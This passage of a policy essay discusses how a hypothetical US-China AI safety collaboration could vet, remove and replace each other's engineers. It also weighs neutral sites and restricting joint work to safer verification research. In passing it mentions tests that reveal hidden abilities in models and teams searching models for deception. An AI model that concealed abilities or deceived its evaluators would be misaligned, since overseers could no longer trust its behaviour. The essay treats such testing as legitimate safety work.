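Dividing the files would not stop the engineer from taking know-how home. After two years she would remember which tests revealed a hidden ability and how the company had tried to repair the model. How much this would help China depends partly on how far behind it is. The National Law Review cites American government tests that put one leading Chinese model about eight months behind the frontier in May 2026 and found another, in July, comparable to an American model about six months old. Her knowledge could hardly save Chinese companies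 more time than that. But a few months would matter a great deal if AI was improving quickly, which is also when both governments would most want a witness.

### Who can send her home

Even if the engineer gets through all of this and proves useful, the United States could still remove her. At Argonne, officials who learned something new about her would have 30 days to decide whether to suspend her and another 45 to make the suspension permanent or lift it, whereas the June letter gave Anthropic 90 minutes.

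The most serious objection to leaving vetting to the host is that the host could use it to exclude a witness. China would want its engineer at the American site in case the United States broke its promises, and a government about to break a promise would have a strong reason to call her a security risk. China could not tell whether the risk was real. The United States would have the same problem if China controlled an American engineer's access in Beijing.

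America's allies have noticed the risk too. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight.

A published rule would be better than a private letter. Mayer Brown's lawyers suggest in an article on Mondaq (2026) that BIS could place AI models of concern in a temporary category of the control list, with technical thresholds that every company could read. China would then at least know what would trigger a restriction, though it would still have no say in the decision.

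### What the two sides could agree beforehand

The members could settle the vetting rules before they choose any staff. They would need an unusual standard, because the engineer's job partly involves contact with Beijing. They could adapt the wording about "undisclosed" ties in the law on the weapons laboratories. The rules could allow declared contact with Beijing but require the engineer's removal for a hidden payment or an attempt to open files outside her role. American officials would have to accept a known link to the Chinese state, which few of them would do today.

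The rules would also have to deal with secret evidence. The FBI might have good reasons to reject someone but be unable to reveal them without exposing a source. The members could let each government refuse a few people a year without explanation and require reasons for any further refusals.

Refusals would do less damage if each country had the right to name a replacement. The station agreement gives each partner the right to provide crew, so another Russian could fly when Roscosmos withdrew Oleg Artemyev. A replacement lets the country keep an observer in the project, though she may need months to understand the work. The right would not help if the host kept rejecting nominees or barred the whole nationality, as the June letters did.

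The project could therefore make its work depend on both sides being present. On the station, the hardware created that dependence. An AI project would have to create it deliberately, for example by pausing any large training run while a member had no approved engineer on site. If the host removed one of these witnesses, its own work would then stop too. But China could stop the project whenever it liked by calling its engineer home, so the pause would need a time limit, and a determined host could wait until the limit expired.

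A neutral site such as Singapore would help in part, because the host could decide who entered the building and neither rival could lock out the other's staff. The project would still be subject to both countries' laws. The United States would keep control over its chips and technology, and China has also asserted control beyond its borders. After the AI company Manus moved from China to Singapore, Beijing still ordered Meta to undo its purchase of the firm and reportedly stopped two of the founders from leaving China. A neutral site would work only if both governments had already promised, in a form that was hard to revoke, not to interfere with its supplies or staff.

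The simplest concession is to do less together. Each country could run weapons tests with its own citizens, which would avoid most of the trouble with the ITAR. Mixed teams could look for deception and other failures in models that both governments fear, and design tools for counting chips or checking how much computing a training run used. Bucknall and colleagues rated research on such verification tools among the safer subjects for rivals to study together. The teams could start with models that anyone can download, since most tests on them need no licence. That would give the teams practice, but Beijing would learn nothing from it about what a closed American laboratory was training.
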